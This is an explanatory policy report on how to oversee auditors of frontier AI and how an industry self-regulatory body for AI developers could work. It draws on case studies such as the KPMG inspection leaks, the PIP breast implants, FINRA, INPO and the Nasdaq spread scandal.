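KPMG did badly in PCAOB inspections in 2014, with roughly twice as many findings as its competitors. The next year it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, supplied more information and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who stayed at the PCAOB but wanted a job at KPMG, leaked later lists.

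In early 2016 KPMG staff used a list of audits due for inspection to revisit those whose files they could still complete. Inspectors who saw these unusually well-prepared files might conclude that KPMG's audits had improved in general. The PCAOB did not discover this itself. In February 2017 a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on a new list and reported it, and KPMG informed the authorities.

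KPMG dismissed several partners, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another over cheating in staff exams. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, KPMG's former head of audit quality, of wire fraud. But in 2022 an appeals court held in a separate case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws, and both convictions were later overturned.

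The PCAOB's funding did not protect it here, because KPMG's influence came from inspectors' hopes of a job there. An AI oversight body would face the same problem on a smaller scale, since a few dozen people might move between the inspectors, the auditors and the developers. It could select audits for inspection at random after the auditor had closed its files, so that no list could leak before then. It would also need cooling-off rules for its staff, and someone other than their managers to investigate leaks.

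### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison.

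Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too, was at fault. A German woman who had her implants removed sued it for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, though they had to act if they saw evidence that a product might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected her claim. In France, an appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

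German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland and were supposed to monitor it, but they could confirm that its procedures were sound without learning what was in PIP's implants. The EU has since required surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Teams from the European Commission and other member states now also help to assess notified bodies, which makes it harder for one country to be lenient with a certifier that brings it business.

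Larkfield could deceive Pell in the same way, by showing it a well-protected model and selling customers a different one. Pell's file would then describe a careful audit of the wrong model. An inspector might notice the difference by buying access as an ordinary customer and repeating some of the attacks, but not by reading the file alone.

### Fines, bans and lawsuits

An inspector's findings matter more if they can lead to a penalty. A ban is the penalty auditors fear most, but the overseer may be unable to impose one. After a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Its collapse reduced the five largest audit firms to four, and regulators have since had reason to avoid destroying another. By contrast, KPMG's $50 million fine was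 less than 1% of its yearly revenue in the United States.

If Pell is one of only three firms that can audit frontier models, banning it would leave two. The overseer would do better to bar individuals, take away Pell's right to audit one type of risk, or put an outside monitor in charge of its next audit.

Penalties can also come late. According to the PCAOB's strategy statement, asking the SEC to review a sanction automatically suspends it until the SEC decides otherwise. This protects firms from an unfair overseer, but a careless auditor can keep working in the meantime. Umesh reports that the PCAOB will now concentrate its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI oversight body with the same policy would tend to act only after an accident, whereas the aim is to find careless audits before one happens.

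Lawsuits could raise *L* without any oversight body. The client can sue its auditor, but it is usually harder for anyone else to do so. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for simple negligence to everyone who might rely on their report, though it allowed claims for fraud. American states still differ on which third parties can sue for negligence. In many states, an insurer might have a claim if Pell knew the insurer would rely on its report. Someone injured in an attack that Larkfield's model made possible would have more trouble, because they had no contract with Pell and probably never read its report.

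Victims who successfully sue an uninsured auditor can recover no more than the auditor has. Compulsory liability insurance would get more money to victims, and insurers might charge careless auditors more or refuse to cover them. But unlimited liability could drive auditors out of a field that needs more of them, or lead them to write reports so heavily qualified that nobody could rely on them.

### Proposals for AI

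*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) was the first broad survey of people who audit algorithms. The researchers listed 438 people and 189 organisations, surveyed 152 practitioners and interviewed ten leading figures. They recommended requiring companies to disclose the main findings of audits so that other experts could review them. They also called for auditors to be formally evaluated and possibly accredited.

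In 2023 a group of practitioners founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to organise the profession and promote standards. A professional association can train auditors and spread good methods quickly. But people who run audit firms helped found this one, and membership is voluntary, so auditors can leave and keep auditing. It therefore has less power over bad auditors than even the old peer review system, which covered every member firm that audited listed companies.

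Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, think that fixed standards for AI audits can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to work with images. Third-party software then turned similar models into agents that could carry out multi-step plans, which the designers of earlier tests had not anticipated. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods. They also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, and they want people whom AI might harm to help decide what auditors check.

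A board that only writes standards would not know whether anyone follows them. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could also revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards, and the body would need the freedom to change as fast as the industry. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, so that an auditor qualified to test for biological risks would not automatically be qualified to judge a company's computer security.

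Creating such a body would take legislation, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that even without it, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay for a public analysis of how many audits there are and how good they are. The analysts could not punish anyone and could see only what companies agreed to show them, but they could compare how much time and access each auditor had.

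### Can inspection work before the methods are settled?

PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards that accountants have developed over decades. Auditors of frontier AI have no comparable standards, so an inspector's disagreement with Pell might be only a difference of opinion.

Repeating the tests helps less than it did in Gujarat. Pell got past Larkfield's safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3%. If a second team succeeded in 20 of 400, or 5%, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 60 in 400, or 15%, would be too different to put down to chance, but the second team might just be better at attacking models. Pell could have been honest and reasonably competent and still have given a misleading result.

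An inspector could check, without settling these arguments, whether Pell tested the version that customers use and whether it reported all 400 attempts or dropped a batch that went badly for Larkfield. The inspector could also check whether the wording became milder between the draft and the final report, and if so, whether Larkfield gave a good reason. Another check is whether anyone on the team applied for a job at Larkfield. Many of the ways a company can influence an audit leave records, though sincere bias usually doesn't.

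Inspection can also improve audit methods. DeFond and Lennox describe how the PCAOB's first standard for auditing companies' financial controls led to expensive, duplicated work. Its inspectors confirmed this in 2006, and the PCAOB replaced the standard the following year. Inspectors then found that auditors were applying the new standard badly, and a few years of critical reports made the auditors stricter. An AI oversight body could collect the results of repeated tests and learn which methods give consistent answers. It could sensibly punish auditors from the start for false records, hidden conflicts of interest and missing results, but not for an unsuccessful method until there is an agreed better one.

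A body that inspects AI auditors would have to work much faster than the PCAOB. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, the PCAOB took an average of eight and a half months to publish a report after an inspection ended. A frontier model may be obsolete by then. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could examine every audit while it was still going on, instead of taking a sample afterwards. But they would then share some responsibility for the audit's conclusion, and might be reluctant to criticise it later.

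Having so few developers also makes it harder to publish inspection reports. The PCAOB leaves the names of audited companies out of its reports, which works when an audit firm has hundreds of clients. If Pell has only three, readers will soon guess which one an inspector means. The overseer would have to either name Larkfield and give it a chance to respond, or leave out details that the public needs.

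The shortage of experts may force an AI oversight body to borrow staff from rival auditors, which would bring back a form of peer review. This could avoid the accountants' mistake if the oversight body picks the reviewers and an auditor can't replace one who criticises it. But three firms that take turns reviewing each other would still have a reason to be lenient, because each would know who would review it next.

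## When self-regulation disciplines an industry and when it protects it

An auditor oversight body would have no power over AI developers, but a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) might. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, but unlike FINRA it would start without a government supervisor. Other industries' experience gives some idea of how much that difference matters.

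### How FINRA works

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join and pay fees. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the budget of its supervisor, the SEC.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to call elderly customers before carrying out unusually large withdrawals. Its staff draft a rule, and its board sends the draft to the SEC. People from outside the industry hold a narrow majority on the board. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and then approves or rejects it, often within a few months. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

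FINRA's examiners then check whether brokers follow the rule. FINRA can fine a firm that doesn't, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a broker's business because there is no other regulator to join. Some brokers have challenged FINRA's power to expel firms as unconstitutional. Critics also say FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

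The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid. For decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that power companies had violated several of the standards. Two years later Congress made compliance mandatory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

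FERC has less control over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can do little if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can itself add or delete an SRO's rules. If an AI body kept proposing weak rules on cyberattacks, a supervisor with FERC's powers could only keep sending them back.

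### Why an SRO may prefer weak enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses an economic model to show why an SRO might enforce its rules weakly even if its members compete hard for customers.

A customer gives a broker money to invest. Only the broker sees whether the investment does well, so a dishonest broker can report a bad result and keep the difference. The SRO may investigate the report and punish a broker who lied. The customer can also encourage honesty by promising a fee for reporting a good result. This fee has to be larger when the SRO investigates less often.

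The SRO chooses how often to investigate, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible. It therefore investigates rarely, so that customers have to pay large fees. Competition doesn't bring the fees down, because customers know that a broker working for a smaller fee would do better by cheating. Weak enforcement thus gives members some of the benefits of price fixing without their agreeing on a price. The SRO still investigates sometimes, because otherwise too many customers would put their money elsewhere.

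Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, give numerical versions of the model. In one of them, an investment returns 200 with a probability of 25% and otherwise returns 20. A broker who lies about a good result gains 180 if nobody investigates and nothing if somebody does. Brokers dislike risk, and the example assumes that they value money by its square root. If the SRO investigates a share *s* of bad reports, the smallest fee that keeps a broker honest satisfies √*fee* = (1 − *s*)√180, so

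*fee* = 180(1 − *s*)².

The table shows what happens at three levels of enforcement if there is no government oversight. The last two columns use different scales, so they can't be added together.

| Bad reports the SRO investigates | Success fee | Customers who invest | Members' welfare | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

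Left alone, the SRO investigates 32% of bad reports, although customers would be better off if it investigated 67%.

Now suppose the government can investigate too. A government investigation costs 40, compared with 10 for the SRO's, and customers bear the cost of both. The government cares about customers and decides after seeing what the SRO does. If the SRO investigates no bad reports, the government investigates 67% of them, and members' welfare is 8. If the SRO investigates 32%, the government investigates another 32%, and members' welfare is 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government investigates none, and members' welfare is 11. The SRO's best choice is now 67%, which raises customers' gain from 7 to 13 without any government investigations.

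Van Koten and Ortmann tested this with 168 people in Prague, who played the SRO or the government for money. In the last few of the ten rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices that the theory predicts, compared with 11% if they had chosen at random. Those playing the government nearly always responded sensibly, but those playing the SRO made more mistakes because they had to predict the government's response.

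William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted a similar arrangement for the stock exchanges. According to the Cato Institute, he wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". But self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over SROs' rules and penalties.

### When the threat fails

The government's threat works only if the government can see what the SRO is doing. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, gives the example of an SRO that could promise to investigate 67% of bad reports and then investigate none. A government that expects this will do all the investigating itself, at four times the cost. Members' welfare is then 8 and customers' gain is 6, both lower than when the SRO keeps its word.

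In experiments with 216 people, most pairs reached this bad outcome. According to van Koten, the government can remedy this without repeating the SRO's work, but it has to verify that the SRO carries out the investigations it announces and punish the SRO if it doesn't.

Better tools for testing AI could make enforcement cheaper without solving the problem. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), which presents an earlier version of the model, shows that an SRO may investigate less when investigations become cheaper. An SRO that enforces weakly to benefit its members has no reason to pass the savings on to customers as stricter enforcement.

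### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without saying how large they should be, so a company could comply by phasing out a poisonous solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association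 expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly.

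The slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, so it would be too strong to say the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study didn't measure accidents, which the programme was also meant to prevent. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half during the period, which the association could have cited as proof of success even though companies outside the programme had done at least as well.

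King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies harder to tell from careful ones. They also point out that companies started it to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe.

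### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every operator joined. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives hear each other's at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance, and its chief executive is embarrassed in front of peers.

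INPO can also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO seldom has to share its assessments with the NRC, because operators know that it can.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But there were no American operators outside INPO to compare its members with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. So the evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't.

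INPO also had an easier job. Most of its members sold electricity at regulated prices in areas where they had no competitors, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a less careful one. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each operator had good reason to care how the others ran theirs.

### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

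The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, had legal powers that INPO lacked. Brokers had to join, NASD could fine or expel them, and the SEC supervised it. NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers known as market makers offered to buy each Nasdaq stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and profited from the difference, called the spread.

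Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they used only even eighths, such as $20¼ and $20½, so the best available spread was never less than 25 cents. If competition would have cut it to 12.5 cents, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them paid an extra $125. Dealers who narrowed the spread got complaints by telephone, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

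The SEC (1996) found that NASD had known about this since 1990. At a meeting that June, a member of its trading committee described the practice as an "ethic" of the market, and the committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended protecting them. NASD still didn't investigate. When two economists published evidence of the practice in 1994, NASD denied that there was a problem and commissioned research to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist let NASD prevent publication by paying $1,000.

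Meanwhile, NASD enforced other rules energetically. Market makers disliked certain brokers who traded heavily through an automatic system for small orders, and NASD made those brokers an enforcement priority. It listed a phone number for reporting violations of the system's rules. But it was lax about the rule that market makers must honour the prices they quote. Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that decided which cases to bring and then judged those cases.

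The SEC (1996) censured NASD in a settlement and ordered a long list of reforms. NASD promised to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. It also hired professional hearing officers and took away the committees' power to block cases. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

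The Mercatus Center reports that FINRA mishandled five credible tips about a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, including one from the SEC. FINRA and NASD also failed to detect Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud. But the SEC missed Madoff too, despite repeated warnings, so it is not clear that a government agency alone would have done better.

### Conditions for effective self-regulation

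| | Responsible Care | INPO | NASD before 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company stay out? | Yes | Only by giving up the industry's insurance | No |
| Penalties | Expulsion, which it never used | Peer pressure, higher premiums and referral to the NRC | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Outside check | None required | NRC inspected the same plants | SEC, which acted years late |
| Effect of one member's misconduct on the others | Damaged their reputation | Could threaten their plants | Wide spreads made them money |

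Legal powers alone don't explain these results. NASD had compulsory membership, real penalties and a government supervisor, but it protected its most powerful members for years. INPO had no legal powers and seems to have done much better. Nuclear operators stood to lose from each other's mistakes, while market makers all profited from wide spreads.

If members profit from misconduct, outsiders must be able to detect it. The two economists needed only records of Nasdaq prices, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge the members and have no stake in protecting them.

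Three famous cases can't prove a general rule, but together with the economic model, they suggest that an SRO needs members that can't simply leave, penalties that cost more than compliance, and enforcement staff whom the members can't overrule. Someone outside the industry must also be able to check the SRO's work and step in if it fails.

### How far AI resembles these industries

Like nuclear operators, AI developers could all face harsh laws after a disaster at one company. But they compete much harder than nuclear operators do. If Larkfield holds back a model for three months of extra testing, its customers can switch to a rival the same day. Thomas cites Anthropic, which said it dropped one of its safety commitments because unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. A rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of holding back, but a voluntary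 rule might not.

A voluntary AI body whose members wrote their own targets would look a lot like Responsible Care. It could also weaken existing checks. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) finds that an SRO's investigations can displace the damage to reputation that would otherwise deter cheating, and leave customers worse off. An insurer that now insists on reading Pell's report, for example, might accept proof of Larkfield's membership instead.

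The model of brokers may overstate how well self-regulation would work for AI. An SRO for brokers can't be too lax, because cheated customers take their money elsewhere. But the potential victims of a biological weapon may not be customers of the developer whose model helped make it, so they would have no business to withdraw. Without pressure from customers, an SRO for AI would depend even more on the government's threat to step in.

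The US government can threaten AI companies. Earlier in 2026, according to Thomas, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. But in the economic model, the government leaves members alone if the SRO does its job. If officials might block Larkfield's model no matter how strictly the SRO had tested it, strict testing would not protect Larkfield. Thomas suggests that the supervisor give the SRO a deadline to write a rule on a particular subject, and write the rule itself if the SRO fails to produce an adequate one.

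The supervisor would also need enough technical staff to tell whether the SRO was doing its job. Suppose the SRO announces that it will try 4,000 attacks on every new model but tries only 400. A supervisor that reads only the SRO's annual report would not notice.

### A regulator with a dozen members

Thomas expects an AI self-regulatory body to have perhaps a dozen members. This would make supervision easier in some ways, because the supervisor could follow every company closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

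It would also give each member much more power. FINRA can expel a typical broker without affecting its own budget or the market. An AI body could depend on its largest contributors, as an audit fund could. To reduce this problem, Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, rather than the developers, at a rate limited by law. The charge would be part of what everyone pays for computing, and no developer could threaten to withhold it.

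A self-regulatory body for AI would be unlikely to expel a major developer if millions of people and businesses relied on its models. Regulators face the same difficulty with the four largest accounting firms. The AI body would need penalties it could realistically impose, such as extra testing, closer monitoring, a fine, or the suspension of a single model.

### Would rivals police each other?

Thomas argues that members would want the SRO to scrutinise their rivals. Rules cost some developers more than others, so somebody will usually gain from enforcing a particular rule. If Larkfield has already spent heavily on computer security, it will be happy to see the SRO punish a competitor that hasn't.

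Rivals can also supply expertise. Larkfield's engineers would probably recognise a misleading safety test faster than a government official. But a company that expects to need leniency from its rivals next year has a reason to be lenient with them now. American audit firms nearly always gave each other clean reviews, although this may be partly because the firm under review chose its reviewer.

In the Nasdaq case, market makers readily complained about brokers who cost them money, but not about the wide spreads they all profited from. AI developers might likewise report a competitor that skipped a required test and released its model early. They would have much less reason to complain if the required test was too easy for everyone, or if the rules did not cover models that companies use only internally. Rivals can therefore help enforce existing rules, but outsiders have to make sure the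 rules are strict enough.

### Would they collude?

Companies in a small group can easily observe and retaliate against each other, which helps them collude. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, and an AI body might have about as many members. Each market maker could see the others' prices and put pressure on anyone who undercut them, so they didn't need an explicit agreement to keep spreads wide. The Justice Department found no evidence that they had all met and made one.

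Some cooperation between AI developers would be good for the public. If they all agree to spend 60 days testing each new model, none loses ground by being careful. But if they agree to delay a cheaper product for 60 days to keep prices high, customers pay more and nobody is safer. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition by agreement, as the central limit on private regulation of AI. An antitrust exemption for safety rules would have to distinguish these two agreements, even though both delay a release by 60 days.

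A supervisor could ask what danger the delay is meant to reduce, whether the companies use the time to run tests, and what the results were. It could also keep discussions of safety separate from those about prices and product plans. Publishing the reasons for each rule would help customers and competitors spot rules that mainly protect profits.

### Would they shut out new companies?

The Heritage Foundation (2017) warns that when government becomes involved in self-regulation, established companies often use it to keep out competitors. At NASD, for example, district committees of members decided which new firms could join, and the SEC found that market makers had too much influence over admissions. The settlement required NASD to adopt objective standards.

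Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in frontier AI, where models already cost billions of dollars to develop and compliance costs little by comparison. That's true for the largest companies. If compliance costs $30 million a year, it adds only 1.5% to a company's $2 billion budget, but 30% to a budget of $100 million. Delay could hurt a new company even more. Larkfield can afford to wait three months for approval, while a start-up with enough money for nine months would use up a third of its money waiting.

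Whether smaller companies face these costs depends on who has to join. Thomas would initially require membership for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only a handful of models now reach. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies, including some whose models are no longer especially dangerous. Existing members might prefer to keep the threshold unchanged, so Thomas would give the supervisor the power to change it.

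The SRO could also publish its tests in advance, set deadlines for its own decisions, and charge smaller companies less. It should not exempt a small company's model from testing if the model is as dangerous as Larkfield's. But Larkfield's executives should not vote on whether a competitor's model has passed.

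## Civil-society and academic seats on the governing body

If Larkfield's executives shouldn't decide whether a competitor's model has passed, someone from outside the industry has to. Outside board members could come from universities or civil society organisations, such as consumer groups, trade unions and human rights charities. They may know things that developers and officials don't, for example how a chatbot's advice has harmed patients. They can also object when the industry and its regulator make a deal that suits them both at the public's expense.

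Outside members may also make the public more willing to accept the body's decisions. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are deciding in private how to govern AI, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

### The case for a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator and a company that deal with each other often can learn to cooperate, but that their familiarity also makes capture easier. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite helped conduct, found that regulators were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, dealt with only one industry, kept sending the same inspectors, and hired many inspectors from that industry. Either cooperation or capture could explain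 this. A self-regulatory body for a dozen AI developers would probably have all four features.

An example from the political scientist John Scholz illustrates the problem. If a factory and its regulator trust each other, the factory spends $2 million on a new process and removes 100 tons of sulphur a year from its emissions. If the factory cheats a trusting regulator, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If the regulator then enforces every rule to the letter, the factory spends $3 million and removes 75 tons.

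Suppose each ton is worth $40,000 to the public. Cracking down on the cheat then gains the public $1 million and costs the factory $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as the weight the regulator gives to the company's interests. If that weight is *a*, the regulator values the crackdown, in millions of dollars, at

(1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 2 = 1 − 3*a*.

A regulator that gives the factory's interests more than a third of the weight will therefore leave the cheat alone, even if it gives the public's interests more weight.

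The same sympathy can also be useful. A regulator might let the factory install its new process and then also demand expensive conventional equipment, which would remove 125 tons but cost the factory $4 million. With these numbers, the regulator stops wanting to make that second demand at the same point, when *a* reaches a third. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable because it makes cooperation safer for companies.

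To keep cooperation without tolerating cheating, they would add a public-interest group as a third party. The group could see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue the company under the same law if the regulator ignored cheating. A seat on an SRO's board gives a group less power, because it doesn't normally include a right to sue.

A business can also serve as the third party. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend buyers' interest in well-made cars, and that flour millers could challenge a deal that keeps wheat expensive. An insurer that pays for AI accidents might play a similar role on the governing body, at least for the accidents it covers.

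The argument is about incentives and has little direct evidence behind it. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups can exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that this kind of collaboration works only in narrow settings, on local issues and among groups willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and some groups that might want a seat think nobody should build it.

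### Who watches the outsiders?

Companies can capture public-interest groups too. A group might depend on a developer's grants, or its director might enjoy being consulted and avoid saying anything that would end the invitations. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "contestable guardianship", under which other groups should know enough about what the current representative agrees to that they can accuse it of selling out and compete for its seat. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, later described the ideal as a circle of guardians who check each other, with no final guardian.

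Even the possibility that an outsider will join may have some effect on a committee. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined some other invitations but asked for drafts and minutes, so those committees knew it was watching and might join later.

Secrecy makes it harder in AI for rival groups to judge what a representative on the governing body agreed to. Some secrecy is necessary, because nobody should circulate the details of a test for biological weapons. The body could at least publish how each member voted and why, with the hazardous details removed.

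Even with several groups on the board, they may share blind spots if the same donors support them all. A few donors have paid for much of the early work on AI safety, as the dispute over effective altruism showed. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest model has only one group, but they designed it for enforcing settled rules and say it would be too narrow for writing new ones. An AI board would both write and enforce rules, so it would need groups with different backers and concerns.

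### FINRA's shrinking public majority

In July 2026 Thomas reported that FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. If one public governor sides with all 10 industry governors, the vote is tied at 11 to 11, and if two do, the industry wins 12 to 10. FINRA's chief executive also has a seat and could break a tie.

By August, FINRA's website listed only 11 public governors, down from 12 in 2024. There were 13 in 2017, according to Stoltmann and Edwards in *FINRA Governance Review*. The industry has had ten seats throughout. The table leaves out the chief executive and assumes that all ten industry governors vote together.

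| Year | Public governors | If one sides with the industry | If two side with the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | Public wins 12–11 | Industry wins 12–11 |
| 2024 | 12 | Tie, 11–11 | Industry wins 12–10 |
| August 2026 | 11 | Industry wins 11–10 | Industry wins 12–9 |

FINRA's board can have between 22 and 25 members, including 11 to 14 public governors, according to an election notice from FINRA (2026). The board is now at the minimum, and FINRA didn't need to give the industry more seats to get there. Thomas wants independent governors on an AI board to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a statute could require that margin.

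Industry governors don't always agree. FINRA reserves three seats for small brokers and three for large ones, whose interests often differ. AI developers also have different interests, but they could unite against a rule that raised costs for all of them.

### Who counts as a member of the public?

Public governors may have close ties to the industry. Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, someone who has worked for a broker in the past year counts as industry. After that, they can become a public governor if they have no "material business relationship" with a broker. Stoltmann and Edwards say the by-laws don't define that phrase.

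FINRA's public governors in August 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Others were former regulators, and one was the top lawyer at a pension fund for Texas teachers. FINRA listed none of them as working for an investors' advocacy group. A former insider who shares the industry's outlook can now decide a close vote, although former insiders also know how the business works and may be its toughest critics.

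Stoltmann and Edwards give William Heyman, FINRA's chairman in 2017, as their main example. Heyman joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance company throughout. They also say he had served for about 14 years despite a limit of two three-year terms, and was a director of a bank that owned a brokerage. Stoltmann led an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so the report isn't neutral. But they also cite government auditors, who found in 2012 that the SEC had checked whether FINRA's board had the right mix of members but hadn't examined the members' conflicts of interest.

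Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call it "composition drift" when a board keeps its formal public majority but its public members' interests move away from the public's.

If an AI body copied FINRA's one-year rule, a Larkfield vice-president could resign and become a public governor 12 months later. A better definition of a public governor would take into account shares, grants and consulting as well as jobs, and would cover the previous several years. The body could also reserve some of the public seats for people who have worked on behalf of consumers, employees or others whom AI might harm.

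### Choosing and removing outside governors

FINRA's board appoints its public governors from candidates that a nominating committee recommends. The committee must have at least as many public members as industry members. If it has four of each and one public member sides with the industry, the industry side has a 5–3 majority on whom to recommend as public governors.

When FINRA was being set up in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator wanted the public governors to be chosen by investors' organisations, such as AARP, which represents older Americans, and the Consumer Federation of America. This would make the governors answerable to investors, but somebody would still have to decide which organisations get to choose. *Tripartism* mentions a proposal to give every citizen vouchers to assign to public-interest groups, with the groups that receive the most qualifying. A simpler method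 for AI would be a law that names organisations from several fields and requires periodic review of the list.

Thomas proposes a dual-approval system in which a nominating committee with an independent majority puts forward candidates, and each candidate needs separate majorities among the industry governors and the independent governors. The supervisor could still reject their choice. Thomas thinks this would produce outsiders whom the industry respects and stop a politically motivated supervisor from filling the board with allies. Somebody else would have to choose the first independent governors, and Thomas suggests that the statute could name them or set up a selection committee that includes civil society.

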